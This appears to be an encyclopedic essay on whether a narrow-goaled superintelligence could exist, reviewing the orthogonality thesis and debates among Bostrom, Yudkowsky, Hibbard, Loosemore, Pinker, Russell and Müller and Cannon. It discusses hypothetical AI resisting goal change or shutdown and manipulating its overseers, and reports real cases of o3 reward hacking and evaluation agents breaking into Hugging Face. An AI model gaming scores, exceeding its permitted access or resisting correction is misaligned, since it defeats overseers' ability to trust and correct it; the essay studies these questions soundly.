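# Can a myopic superintelligence exist?

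## What would a myopic superintelligence be?

A myopic superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that thinks far better than any human but pursues an aim most people would regard as short-sighted or absurdly narrow. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with paperclips standing in for any arbitrary goal. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

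A persistent objection to the example is that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would surely notice that paperclips are not worth destroying a planet for. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with earlier critics that maximizing paperclips "can hardly be interpreted as a sign of intelligence". Rafizadeh offers a version of the objection in a newspaper column, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, which asks whether the highest intelligence might favour kindness over domination. Rafizadeh appeals to a personal impression that very intelligent people tend to be kind, but people have a biology and an upbringing that a machine would lack. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reject the objection. They deny that a highly intelligent system must come to find such a goal dumb and take up art or human happiness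 instead.

### Agents, goals and intelligence

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that steer towards some outcomes rather than others. A machine "wants" paperclips if its choices steer towards making them, whether or not it has feelings. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. The paperclip maximizer seeks steel instrumentally, so it would switch to another material if that made more paperclips.

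*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers reply that the word should also cover the ability to reflect on ends. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence more broadly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". His 2003 paper had listed "general wisdom" among the fields in which such an intellect would excel, which gives the critics some support, since hardly anyone would call a paperclip maximizer wise. The 2014 definition drops the list but leaves open whether judging goals is one of the domains.

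Two theses from the 2012 paper frame most of the debate. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom grants some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that a combination of goal and intelligence that lasts in one environment may not last in another.

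Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis claims that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, better thinking, better technology, more resources and goal integrity, which means keeping one's final goal unchanged. For example, more computers could help both a machine that counts grains of sand and one that calculates the digits of pi, even though their final goals have nothing in common.

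### Three kinds of narrowness

The word "myopic" covers three traits that can occur separately. Temporal myopia means giving little or no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon. Single-mindedness means having only one final goal, or very few. Unreflectiveness means never asking whether one's final goal is worth having.

The paperclip maximizer is single-minded, but it is about as far from temporal myopia as an agent can get. In the 2012 version, it aims to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future light cone, which is all the space and time its actions could ever affect. Bostrom's discussion of how such machines would gather resources includes space probes they might launch a hundred million years from now. A paperclip maximizer could also be reflective. It could study its goal at length, compare it with others and still keep it.

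For temporal myopia the better example is a machine that only answers questions, which writers on AI safety call an oracle. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes one that cares only about the reward for its next output and has no concern for the state of the world many questions later. Suppose, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) does, that the permitted answers are the names of n companies and the implicit question is whose stock will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week the machine receives the reward

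R = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where r is the rank of the company that it named. With ten companies, the best performer earns it 1, the third best about 0.78 and the worst 0. The week after contributes nothing. Yet to score well the machine would have to know a great deal about firms, markets and the people who trade in them.

An agent with a short horizon doesn't necessarily know much about its world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that are perfect at every goal they must reach with their next action, and proves that nobody could work out from their behaviour alone how likely each action is to lead to each result. Such an agent may need only a sketchy picture of its world. The stock-picker needs to know more because its score depends on a week of events. Bostrom allows for temporal myopia in a superintelligence. He says one reason a superintelligence might leave a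 technology undeveloped is a very high discount rate, meaning that it values future benefits much less than immediate ones.

The oracle has both a single goal and a short horizon, but an agent can also have one of these traits without the other. Someone who wants good food, company, music and sleep today, and gives no thought to next month, is temporally myopic but has many final goals. A farmer who improves his land for his grandchildren, serves his village and keeps his religion, all because his parents did, may never have asked whether any of it is worth doing. He is unreflective, though he has a long horizon and many aims.

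The paperclip maximizer already thinks ahead, so it is no objection to say that a superintelligence would do so. A critic has to argue that a superintelligence would care about more than one thing, or that it would examine its only goal and judge it inadequate.

### Two ways to limit oneself

Critics also predict that a superintelligence would limit itself, which could mean two things. It might abandon or soften its narrow goal, for instance by coming to value human lives alongside paperclips. Or it might keep the goal unchanged but restrain its pursuit, perhaps by making a few million paperclips and leaving the rest of the planet alone.

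This kind of restraint is at least coherent. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Relentless pursuit is a feature of one model of agency, the utility maximizer, which ranks all outcomes on a single consistent scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score, but real systems need not fit that model.

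An agent that has come to value human lives has a reason to spare them in any situation, whereas an agent that holds back because cooperation currently yields more paperclips loses its reason if that changes. Bostrom considers a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi and which behaves well because this helps it calculate more of them. He writes that if it ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Moderate behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a machine's goal has become moderate.

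### The argument in premises

The critics' reasoning, stripped of paperclips, comes to this:

1. A superintelligence greatly surpasses human beings in every domain of interest.
2. Spotting and correcting one's own narrowness is a domain of interest.
3. So a superintelligence would not be obviously narrow.

The reasoning is that people can already see what is wrong with a life devoted to paperclips, so a mind better at noticing such things would have noticed it first and corrected it. The word "obviously" is necessary because the argument does not rule out a superintelligence that is narrow in some way too subtle for any human to detect.

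A well-known variant puts ethics in the second premise. Häggström (2021) reconstructs it in order to reject it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. According to this variant, ethical reasoning is clearly a domain of interest, so a superintelligence would reason about ethics far better than people do, would see how wrong it is to kill everyone to make office supplies, and would change its goal.

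The first premise is slightly stronger than Bostrom's definition, which covers only "virtually all" domains. In the 2012 paper, he also remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. A defender of the paperclip maximizer could simply declare that judging goals is the exception. That reply is easy but suspicious, because it makes the machine bad at only one thing, which happens to be the one the scenario depends on.

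A more serious gap is that the premises are about what the machine is able to do, while the conclusion is about what it will be like. Häggström adopts from his opponents a useful distinction between being able to reflect on a goal, actually reflecting on it, revising it as a result, and acting on the revision. A superintelligence has the ability by definition, but the other three steps need further argument.

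A paperclip maximizer could establish as a matter of fact that it values one thing, that human beings value many, and that they would call it narrow. But correcting the narrowness presupposes that it is an error, and something can be an error only by some standard. Someone who collects only Belgian stamps knows that the collection is narrow and sees nothing to correct. Häggström says that an agent asking whether another goal would be better than its own needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another.

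The makers' intentions could supply a standard for judging the agent's goal, since they presumably did not want the planet turned into paperclips. The standard could also be a truth about what is worth wanting that binds any reasoner, if such truths exist. Or it could be the agent's present goal, in which case devotion to paperclips is not an error. The premises don't specify which of these standards the machine would apply, and the critics' case depends on the answer.

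### Impossible, irrational or unlikely

"A superintelligence would not be narrow" can express three claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that a narrow superintelligence is impossible, which directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) expresses this claim as the impossibility of some combinations of intelligence and objective. A single workable design for a paperclip maximizer would refute the claim that such agents are impossible. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that the thesis is only that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, so some designs may be unable to take on every goal.

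Yudkowsky also defends the stronger thesis that an agent with a strange goal need not be twisted or inefficient in any way beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The critics could reject this thesis while granting that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might exist. They could argue that whatever kept it from seeing that its goal is pointless would also make it worse at other thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that such a handicap would refute his stronger thesis.

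Heylighen has a separate argument that a myopic superintelligence is impossible. He argues that a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant, and that an intelligence separated from them would face more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. This counts against a mind with no sense of relevance, but it is less clear that it counts against a single-minded one, which could already sort much of what matters from what doesn't by whether it affects the number of paperclips.

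A more modest claim is that a narrow superintelligence could exist but would be irrational. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which he frames in terms of intelligence so that he doesn't have to decide whether some final goals are contrary to reason. A paperclip maximizer that was irrational in this richer sense would make just as many paperclips, and Bostrom warns that questions about rationality should not blind anyone to systems that are irrational but very powerful.

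The weakest claim is that nobody is likely to build a myopic superintelligence. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which, as both Bostrom and Yudkowsky say, concerns what could exist, not what engineers will find easy or choose to make. Evidence for or against the claim has to come from how people build AI systems. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Heylighen replies that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. Bostrom's remark predates those systems and best fits a machine whose goal a programmer writes by hand.

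### What catastrophe scenarios need

The best-known argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity combines the two theses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the reasoning. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, then nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a new agent, that it will not do so. And an agent with superhuman abilities that sought power would threaten everyone. If high intelligence ruled out bad goals, the argument would fail at its first step. In that case, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, the probability of certain undesirable goals would fall to zero past a certain level of intelligence, and giving machines acceptable goals would be much easier.

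These scenarios depend largely on the agent's single-mindedness. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) divides instrumental convergence into claims of increasing strength: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad observes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with only one final goal has no competing value of this sort to stop it.

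But having more goals would not by itself make a machine safe. One that valued paperclips, staples and the digits of pi would be less single-minded than the paperclip maximizer but no safer. Thorstad's scruples restrain him because of what they are about. The critics' argument therefore requires a superintelligence to broaden its concerns to include the people in its way.

Temporal myopia has nearly the opposite implications for safety. An agent that cares only about its next answer has little use for power it could exercise next year, so some researchers want to build short-sighted agents. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* treats it as crucial that this kind of oracle not care about later rewards. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents by crediting each action only with its immediate reward, not with the later rewards it makes possible. The aim is to prevent agents from taking several steps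 to set up a reward hack, which is a way of scoring well on a task that the designers did not intend. Human overseers supply the foresight by giving more reward to actions they expect to turn out well.

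## Would it see that its narrow goal is not what its makers meant?

Nobody who asks a machine for paperclips wants the planet turned into them, and a superintelligence would know that. The critics expect it to stop once it sees that it is about to do something its makers never intended, and a machine that couldn't see this would hardly be a superintelligence. Their argument needs no claims about ethics or what is truly worth wanting, only that the machine understands people well enough to recognize what they meant.

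Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, gave this puzzle its name in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2013). The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines because they expect the machines to be too dumb to have common sense.

### Smiley faces

The dispute goes back to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted superintelligent machines to love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more complex machines. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes this passage as an example of what not to do.

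Yudkowsky had first objected in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. Suppose the recognizer is a neural network trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people. It might classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face the same way as a human smile. A superintelligence that valued whatever the network classified as a smile could then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already picking out particular people in surveillance video. He told Yudkowsky that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognize human expressions better than people do.

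But Hibbard's own design has two parts, which the charge treats as one. The machine learns about the world, and would certainly learn to tell a drawing from a face. The recognizer scores outcomes, and the machine acts to raise the score. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only that the recognizer give drawings and faces the same score. The machine could then understand the difference in detail and still make drawings, because they are easier to make.

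Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, denied that an AI has a self separate from its code that could object to what the code does. Hibbard seemed to him to imagine an AI that reviews its program and rejects it if it does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," Yudkowsky wrote. He cited an old story about an army neural network that was supposed to spot tanks. In the usual telling, which may be apocryphal, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks in them happened to be taken on cloudy days. That result looks foolish only in comparison with what the programmers intended, and Yudkowsky says that a network the size of a galaxy would have done the same.

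Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on examples such as primitive neural networks. Hibbard has a point, because if the recognizer is better than any human at telling happy people from everything else, it will not mistake molecular smiley faces for happy people.

Yudkowsky made two replies in a later paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). First, a million training pictures would not determine how a network classifies something unlike any of them, and a superintelligence could make many such things. Second, even if the recognizer rejected every fake, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed, and hardly anyone thinks a good future consists of smiling faces alone. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on any mistake in perception.

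Hibbard had changed his proposal by 2004. In the newer version, the machines never stop learning to recognize happiness, and they learn partly from whether people agree with their judgments. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, but there seems to be one, because when people can correct the recognizer, their objections change the machine's goal as well as its beliefs. However, the machine would also gain a reason to influence the people who correct it, and Hibbard's revision offers no obvious protection against that.

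Hibbard's design relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it reward. In another message on the list, Hibbard discussed the view that this method could make a machine intelligent but could not make it friendly. The argument is that a machine can correct a false belief about steel when its predictions about steel fail, but a goal its makers didn't intend doesn't cause failed predictions. The makers can correct the goal with rewards and frowns, but only in response to what they see the machine do, and they won't see it manufacture molecular smiley faces until it is able to. By then, Yudkowsky wrote, "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by all the smileys.

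### Brilliant and imbecilic

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) generalizes Hibbard's complaint. He calls the catastrophe scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The scenarios also assume, he says, that a machine able to work out how to rewire brains would be idiotic enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. For Pinker, intelligence itself includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context and to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

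Pinker is surely right about the interpretation of speech. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean "make people smile" would also misunderstand contracts, jokes and threats, and would be easy to outwit. But earlier in the same essay he says that goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He uses this against the idea that clever machines would crave domination. It counts equally against the idea that they would be eager to do what people meant, since a con artist can also be good at reading people's intentions without wanting to serve them.

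Pinker repeated the charge in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), the Future of Life Institute's recording of his conversation with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Pinker agreed that an extremely powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but called it "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. A menacing superintelligence would then be impossible by definition, but engineers could still build a machine that was extremely good at achieving the wrong thing.

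Pinker also pointed out that even stupid artefacts serve several ends. A car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell called the number of goals a red herring. However many goals the designers list, together they rank possible futures, and the list will leave something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, because nobody is discussing whether to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer will typically push anything omitted from the list to extreme values if that helps it achieve the listed goals.

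Russell doubts that testing could give much confidence about a machine more powerful than the human race. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug. Russell also recalls that Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it on a global scale. When Russell asked about optimizing for clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

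The anecdote weakens Pinker's claim that competent people don't make such mistakes. It also supports his view a little, since Facebook noticed the mistake and corrected it, though that is easier with software that can't resist correction.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Hibbard and Pinker mostly appeal to a sense that great cleverness and great stupidity do not go together. The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore tried to find an actual contradiction. His 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, is named after a scenario in which a machine told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The machine carries on even when its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind.

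His argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning is fallible.
2. The machine in the scenario concludes that it should install the drips, and acts on this although there is overwhelming evidence that the conclusion is a mistake.
3. It therefore acts as if its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. No coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction between knowing that it is fallible and acting as if it were infallible.
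5. So the machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context.

Loosemore supports the first step by listing facts that the machine could hardly fail to know about itself. It is often unclear what its more abstract concepts apply to. New information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities contain errors. An update to its reasoning engine may change its conclusions in unexpected ways. Because its resources are limited, it must cut its searches short, so an answer may depend on where it stopped.

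He thinks the doctrine comes from a particular picture of how to build a mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. A machine built this way represents the world in explicit statements, using symbols that each have a clear meaning. Its goals are also explicit statements, which it breaks into subgoals, and it chooses among actions as a utility maximizer does.

Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements, most with no clear meaning of their own, keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motives would arise in the same way from a large amount of context, so no single badly written goal could send it off course. Loosemore counts human beings as swarm relaxation systems, which gives about seven billion working examples, while there are none of a logical machine with general intelligence.

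In the last step, the logical machine turns itself into a swarm. In a longer version of the paper, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the machine recommends this change to its engineers long before anyone gives it access to dopamine. It does so because it predicts that it will otherwise become unstable, and human values play no part in the decision. The usual complaint that critics project human decency onto machines therefore doesn't apply to Loosemore, who claims only to hold the machine to ordinary standards of consistency.

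The longer version also argues that a machine that dismisses overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably dismissed such evidence throughout its development. If so, it is hard to see how it learned enough to become superintelligent.

### Knowing and caring

The trouble starts at the second step, because "the conclusion" could mean either of two things. One is that the drip is what the programmers meant, and their protests are overwhelming evidence against that. The other is that the drip will produce the most pleasure, where pleasure is a certain measurable state of the brain. The protests have hardly any bearing on this second conclusion. Since the machine's goal was never to do what the programmers intended, it can accept everything they tell it about their intentions and carry on.

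In a discussion of Loosemore's essay *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a critic replies that the machine listens to the protests, understands them and updates its beliefs, but that the new beliefs have little to do with its goal. The slogan for this position is "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

The usual formula for a utility maximizer shows where fallibility comes in. Such an agent gives each action *a* the value

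EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o),

and takes the action with the highest value. The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a, e) is the probability of an outcome given the action and the evidence *e*, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Evidence enters the formula only through P. Almost everything on Loosemore's list of fallibilities concerns P too, or the quality of the calculation. None of it gives the agent a reason to swap U for another function, even if it learns for certain that its makers would have preferred the other one.

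An agent like this could be humble. If it worried about its own errors, it would check the dose, try the drip on a few people first and keep spare pumps, all of which would make the drip work better. People, too, can know what someone intended without caring about it. A tax adviser who exploits a loophole usually knows what the legislature meant, and may even be better at the job for knowing it.

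Loosemore answers in the discussion that he defined the doctrine to cover exactly this case, in which the machine has massive evidence that an action is inconsistent with the goal statement meant to justify it, but sticks to a literal reading of the statement anyway. He thinks the reply that the machine simply has a different goal repeats a position he had already argued was incoherent.

But it matters whether the goal is a statement. Suppose the machine's goal is to carry out the sentence "maximize human happiness", whatever that turns out to mean. Then evidence about what English speakers mean by happiness is relevant to the goal, and a machine that ignored it would be making a mistake by its own standards. Now suppose the goal is a scoring procedure, which one commenter on Loosemore's longer essay calls B001. The programmers labeled it "benevolence", but they would have been happier with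 a different procedure, B002. B001 contains no sentence for the machine to interpret, and the commenter asks why a machine built to maximize B001 would change itself to maximize B002. Loosemore replied that this repeated the standard story without engaging with his argument, but he gave no reason why the machine would make the change.

Engineers could presumably build either sort of machine, so a definition of "goal" won't settle which sort a superintelligence would be. Loosemore's strongest point is the first on his list, the unclear reach of abstract concepts. If a machine treats "happiness" as an ordinary concept and revises all its concepts as it learns, its goal will change with its understanding. But the goal won't necessarily move towards what the makers meant. A machine that refined its concept of pleasure by studying brains might become more convinced that the drip was right.

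The argument about the machine's upbringing is also much weaker here. A machine that does not share its makers' goal can still learn from evidence about physics, engineering and human psychology as well as any other learner. Loosemore grants in the discussion that certain planning mechanisms would produce the bizarre behaviour in the scenarios. He isn't worried, because he expects the goal systems of machines with these mechanisms to make them behave incoherently all the time, which would stop them from learning enough to outsmart humanity. That may be true of a machine that keeps misreading its instructions, but a paperclip maximizer is not incoherent in this way, since everything it does is aimed at making paperclips.

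Loosemore makes a similar charge against the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that goal-driven systems will try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off unless their makers take special precautions. Loosemore says that only a machine that accepted the doctrine would be so fanatical. This is true of some of the more lurid versions of Omohundro's argument. But a machine doesn't have to think itself infallible to see that more resources would probably help, and one that expects to make mistakes has, if anything, more use for reserves.

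The fifth step could come true without helping anyone. A machine that knows its reasoning is brittle has good reason to adopt a more flexible way of thinking. But it would judge the possible designs by its present goal, as Bostrom's idea of goal integrity implies, so it would prefer a design that reasoned better and kept the goal of putting everyone on a drip to one that reasoned better but dropped that goal. Loosemore's contradiction would not make the machine change its goal, though it might find some other fault with the goal by reflecting on it, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suggest, or by learning moral truths that motivate whoever grasps them.

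### Who checks the code?

According to Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, the argument keeps coming back because people picture a ghost in the machine, an agent with good sense of its own that receives the code as a set of instructions. The ghost can then refuse an instruction that would turn out badly, or reinterpret it to allow for the programmer's mistake. But the machine has only the good sense that its code and its learning give it, so someone would have to build in the ability to judge its instructions.

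Loosemore accepts this and proposes to build one. Part of the program, which he calls the checking code, would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but warned that programmers can get this code wrong too. A machine that aims to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might find that the best way is to rewire their brains.

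Loosemore finds this absurd, because a machine that must ask before it acts should have asked before it rewired anyone. He thinks Yudkowsky has, without saying so, ranked efficiency above every other directive, when designers could just as easily rank it near the bottom.

This is a fair objection. A machine that tries to maximize its makers' approval differs from one that may do nothing without it, and a check that covered every action and could not be overridden would stop the nanny. But then the machine is safe because of the check, which somebody had to design correctly. Loosemore goes much further, concluding that even the worst-designed logical machine will never become dangerous, because it will notice the contradiction and repair itself. But a machine whose makers left out the check, or got it wrong, has no evident reason to install a good one.

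### A goal that refers to the makers

Knowing that it can be wrong keeps a machine from harming people against its makers' wishes only if those wishes are part of its goal. Russell has proposed building machines with such a goal. In his conversation with Pinker, he describes an AI that knows it does not know how humans rank possible futures, and says that this changes how it behaves.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose the machine wants to do whatever people want, and thinks there is a 90% chance that they want the drip. If they do, installing it is worth 10. If they don't, it is worth −1,000. Going ahead at once has an expected value of

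0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91.

Asking first costs 1 in delay, and the machine installs the drip only if people say yes. That is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8,

so it asks. More generally, let *p* be the probability that people want the plan, *h* the harm if they don't, and *c* the cost of asking. If people answer truthfully and the machine abides by the answer, asking is better whenever c < (1 − p)h. The more serious a mistake would be, the more the machine will put up with to avoid it.

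*h* is zero for the nanny with its fixed measure of pleasure, because people who did not want the drip produce as much of the right brain state as people who did. The nanny may be just as unsure as Russell's machine about what people want, but that uncertainty does not make it any worse at achieving its goal.

This means a conditional version of Loosemore's argument holds. If a machine's goal is to do what its makers want, and it knows that it may have misjudged what they want, then ignoring their protests would be incoherent. Such a machine could still be single-minded in the strict sense of having only one final goal, but it would give way when people objected because that goal includes everything they care about.

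Russell does not claim to have solved the problem. Human preferences change, and anything a machine does will affect them. In the calculation above, the machine might do best by changing people's preferences so that they say yes and mean it. This is a subtler form of Yudkowsky's problem with the rewired programmers. Russell says that nobody yet knows which changes to people's preferences would be reasonable for a machine to cause.

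### What language models do

Today's AI systems look more like Loosemore's swarms than like the logic engines he attacked. A large language model contains billions of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. It interprets each word in the light of the text around it, and nobody has written its goals into it as a list of statements. The match is not exact, because Loosemore imagined elements that settle into agreement with one another, whereas developers train language models by adjusting the numbers to improve a score. Still, he was closer than his opponents. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) have in mind a machine with a utility function over states of affairs, and they compare a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values.

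Hibbard, Pinker and Loosemore expected capable machines to understand what people mean, and so far they have been largely right. Current chatbots are not much like the Golem Genie: if someone asks how to make a lonely uncle happy, they will suggest visits and phone calls rather than dopamine.

Researchers can now test the separate question of whether the machines act on what they understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models programming and research tasks and looked for reward hacks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, but in under 1% of its runs on HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR thought the gap was at least partly because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see how the scoring worked.

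In one case, o3's task was to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that instead of writing faster code. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

This is awkward for Loosemore in particular. o3 could weigh context and say what the user wanted, yet it had done something else. It didn't break down because of the contradiction or ask to be redesigned. The critics can fairly reply that o3 was not a superintelligence. They can also reply that a model might take a shortcut without considering the user's wishes at all, and condemn the shortcut only when asked about it later. That would be a failure of attention, which greater intelligence might fix.

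The cheating runs also don't show that o3 had a narrow final goal. Training rewards models for high scores, and it may leave them with a loose collection of habits that appear in some settings and not in others. The large difference between the two sets of tasks would fit either such habits or an agent that always wants a high score and cheats only where it sees a way to do so. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow a model's choices across many unrelated situations, as they try to do in experiments on the coherence of models' preferences.

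A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

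The agents probably didn't think this was what the people running the evaluation wanted, though their conduct alone doesn't show what they believed. They pursued a narrow aim by sophisticated means, a combination Pinker calls self-refuting. But being interested in the scorer during an evaluation is very different from having a stable final goal. An agent might investigate the scorer because it values high scores for their own sake, or only because it has picked up the habit of finding out how it will be marked. One way to distinguish the two would be to test whether the interest persists when there is no score to gain.

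## Would it reflect on its goal and replace it?

A machine may know exactly what its makers meant and have no reason to care. Perhaps it could find a reason by examining its goal. People sometimes spend years on a career or a cause, ask whether it was worth it, and quit. A mind that thinks far better than any human ought to be better at questioning its goals too, and making as many paperclips as possible doesn't look like a goal it would keep after much scrutiny.

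Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build an objection on this thought. They reduce the standard case for fearing superintelligence to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

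Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a charitable reading of "intelligence", but that this reading differs between the two. Because the word changes meaning, the premises together don't prove the conclusion.

The singularity claim requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities. It describes a mind like a human one but greater in every ability, which is why people could not hope to control it. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence fits this reading.

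The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent of this kind gets better at reaching its goal but never reviews the goal itself. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. It learns about its surroundings to collect reward, but has no procedure for revising what counts as reward.

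An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold only for the part of the machine's mind that finds ways to achieve its goals, while the rest might examine those goals.

They go further and say that Bostrom's thesis, applied to general intelligence, would deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. That seems too strong, because the thesis allows every superintelligence to be superb at reflecting on goals, as long as some could do so and still want paperclips. The disagreement is therefore about whether reflection would lead a superintelligence to replace such a goal.

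### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon also consider whether the whole argument could work with instrumental intelligence alone. They ask how a machine with only that kind of intelligence could endanger anyone. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero play far better than any human but endanger nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if someone switches it off. It might study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. To reason this way, the computer has to stop treating the chessboard as its whole problem. Müller and Cannon call such a limited view of what is relevant a frame, and they regard the ability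 to move between frames as an important feature of general intelligence.

They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is. As the battlefield changes, she works out which goals matter now, and she may realize that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

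If a machine can't widen its frame beyond chess, it considers only the game and is harmless. If it can, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should start to consider power stations and psychology but not whether winning at chess is worth all this.

The army example doesn't quite support them, though. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so taking a wider view leads her to change an instrumental goal for the sake of a final goal she never questions. The adult who lets the child win presumably cared more about a pleasant afternoon than about the game from the start. Everyone in this debate accepts that clever agents revise their instrumental goals.

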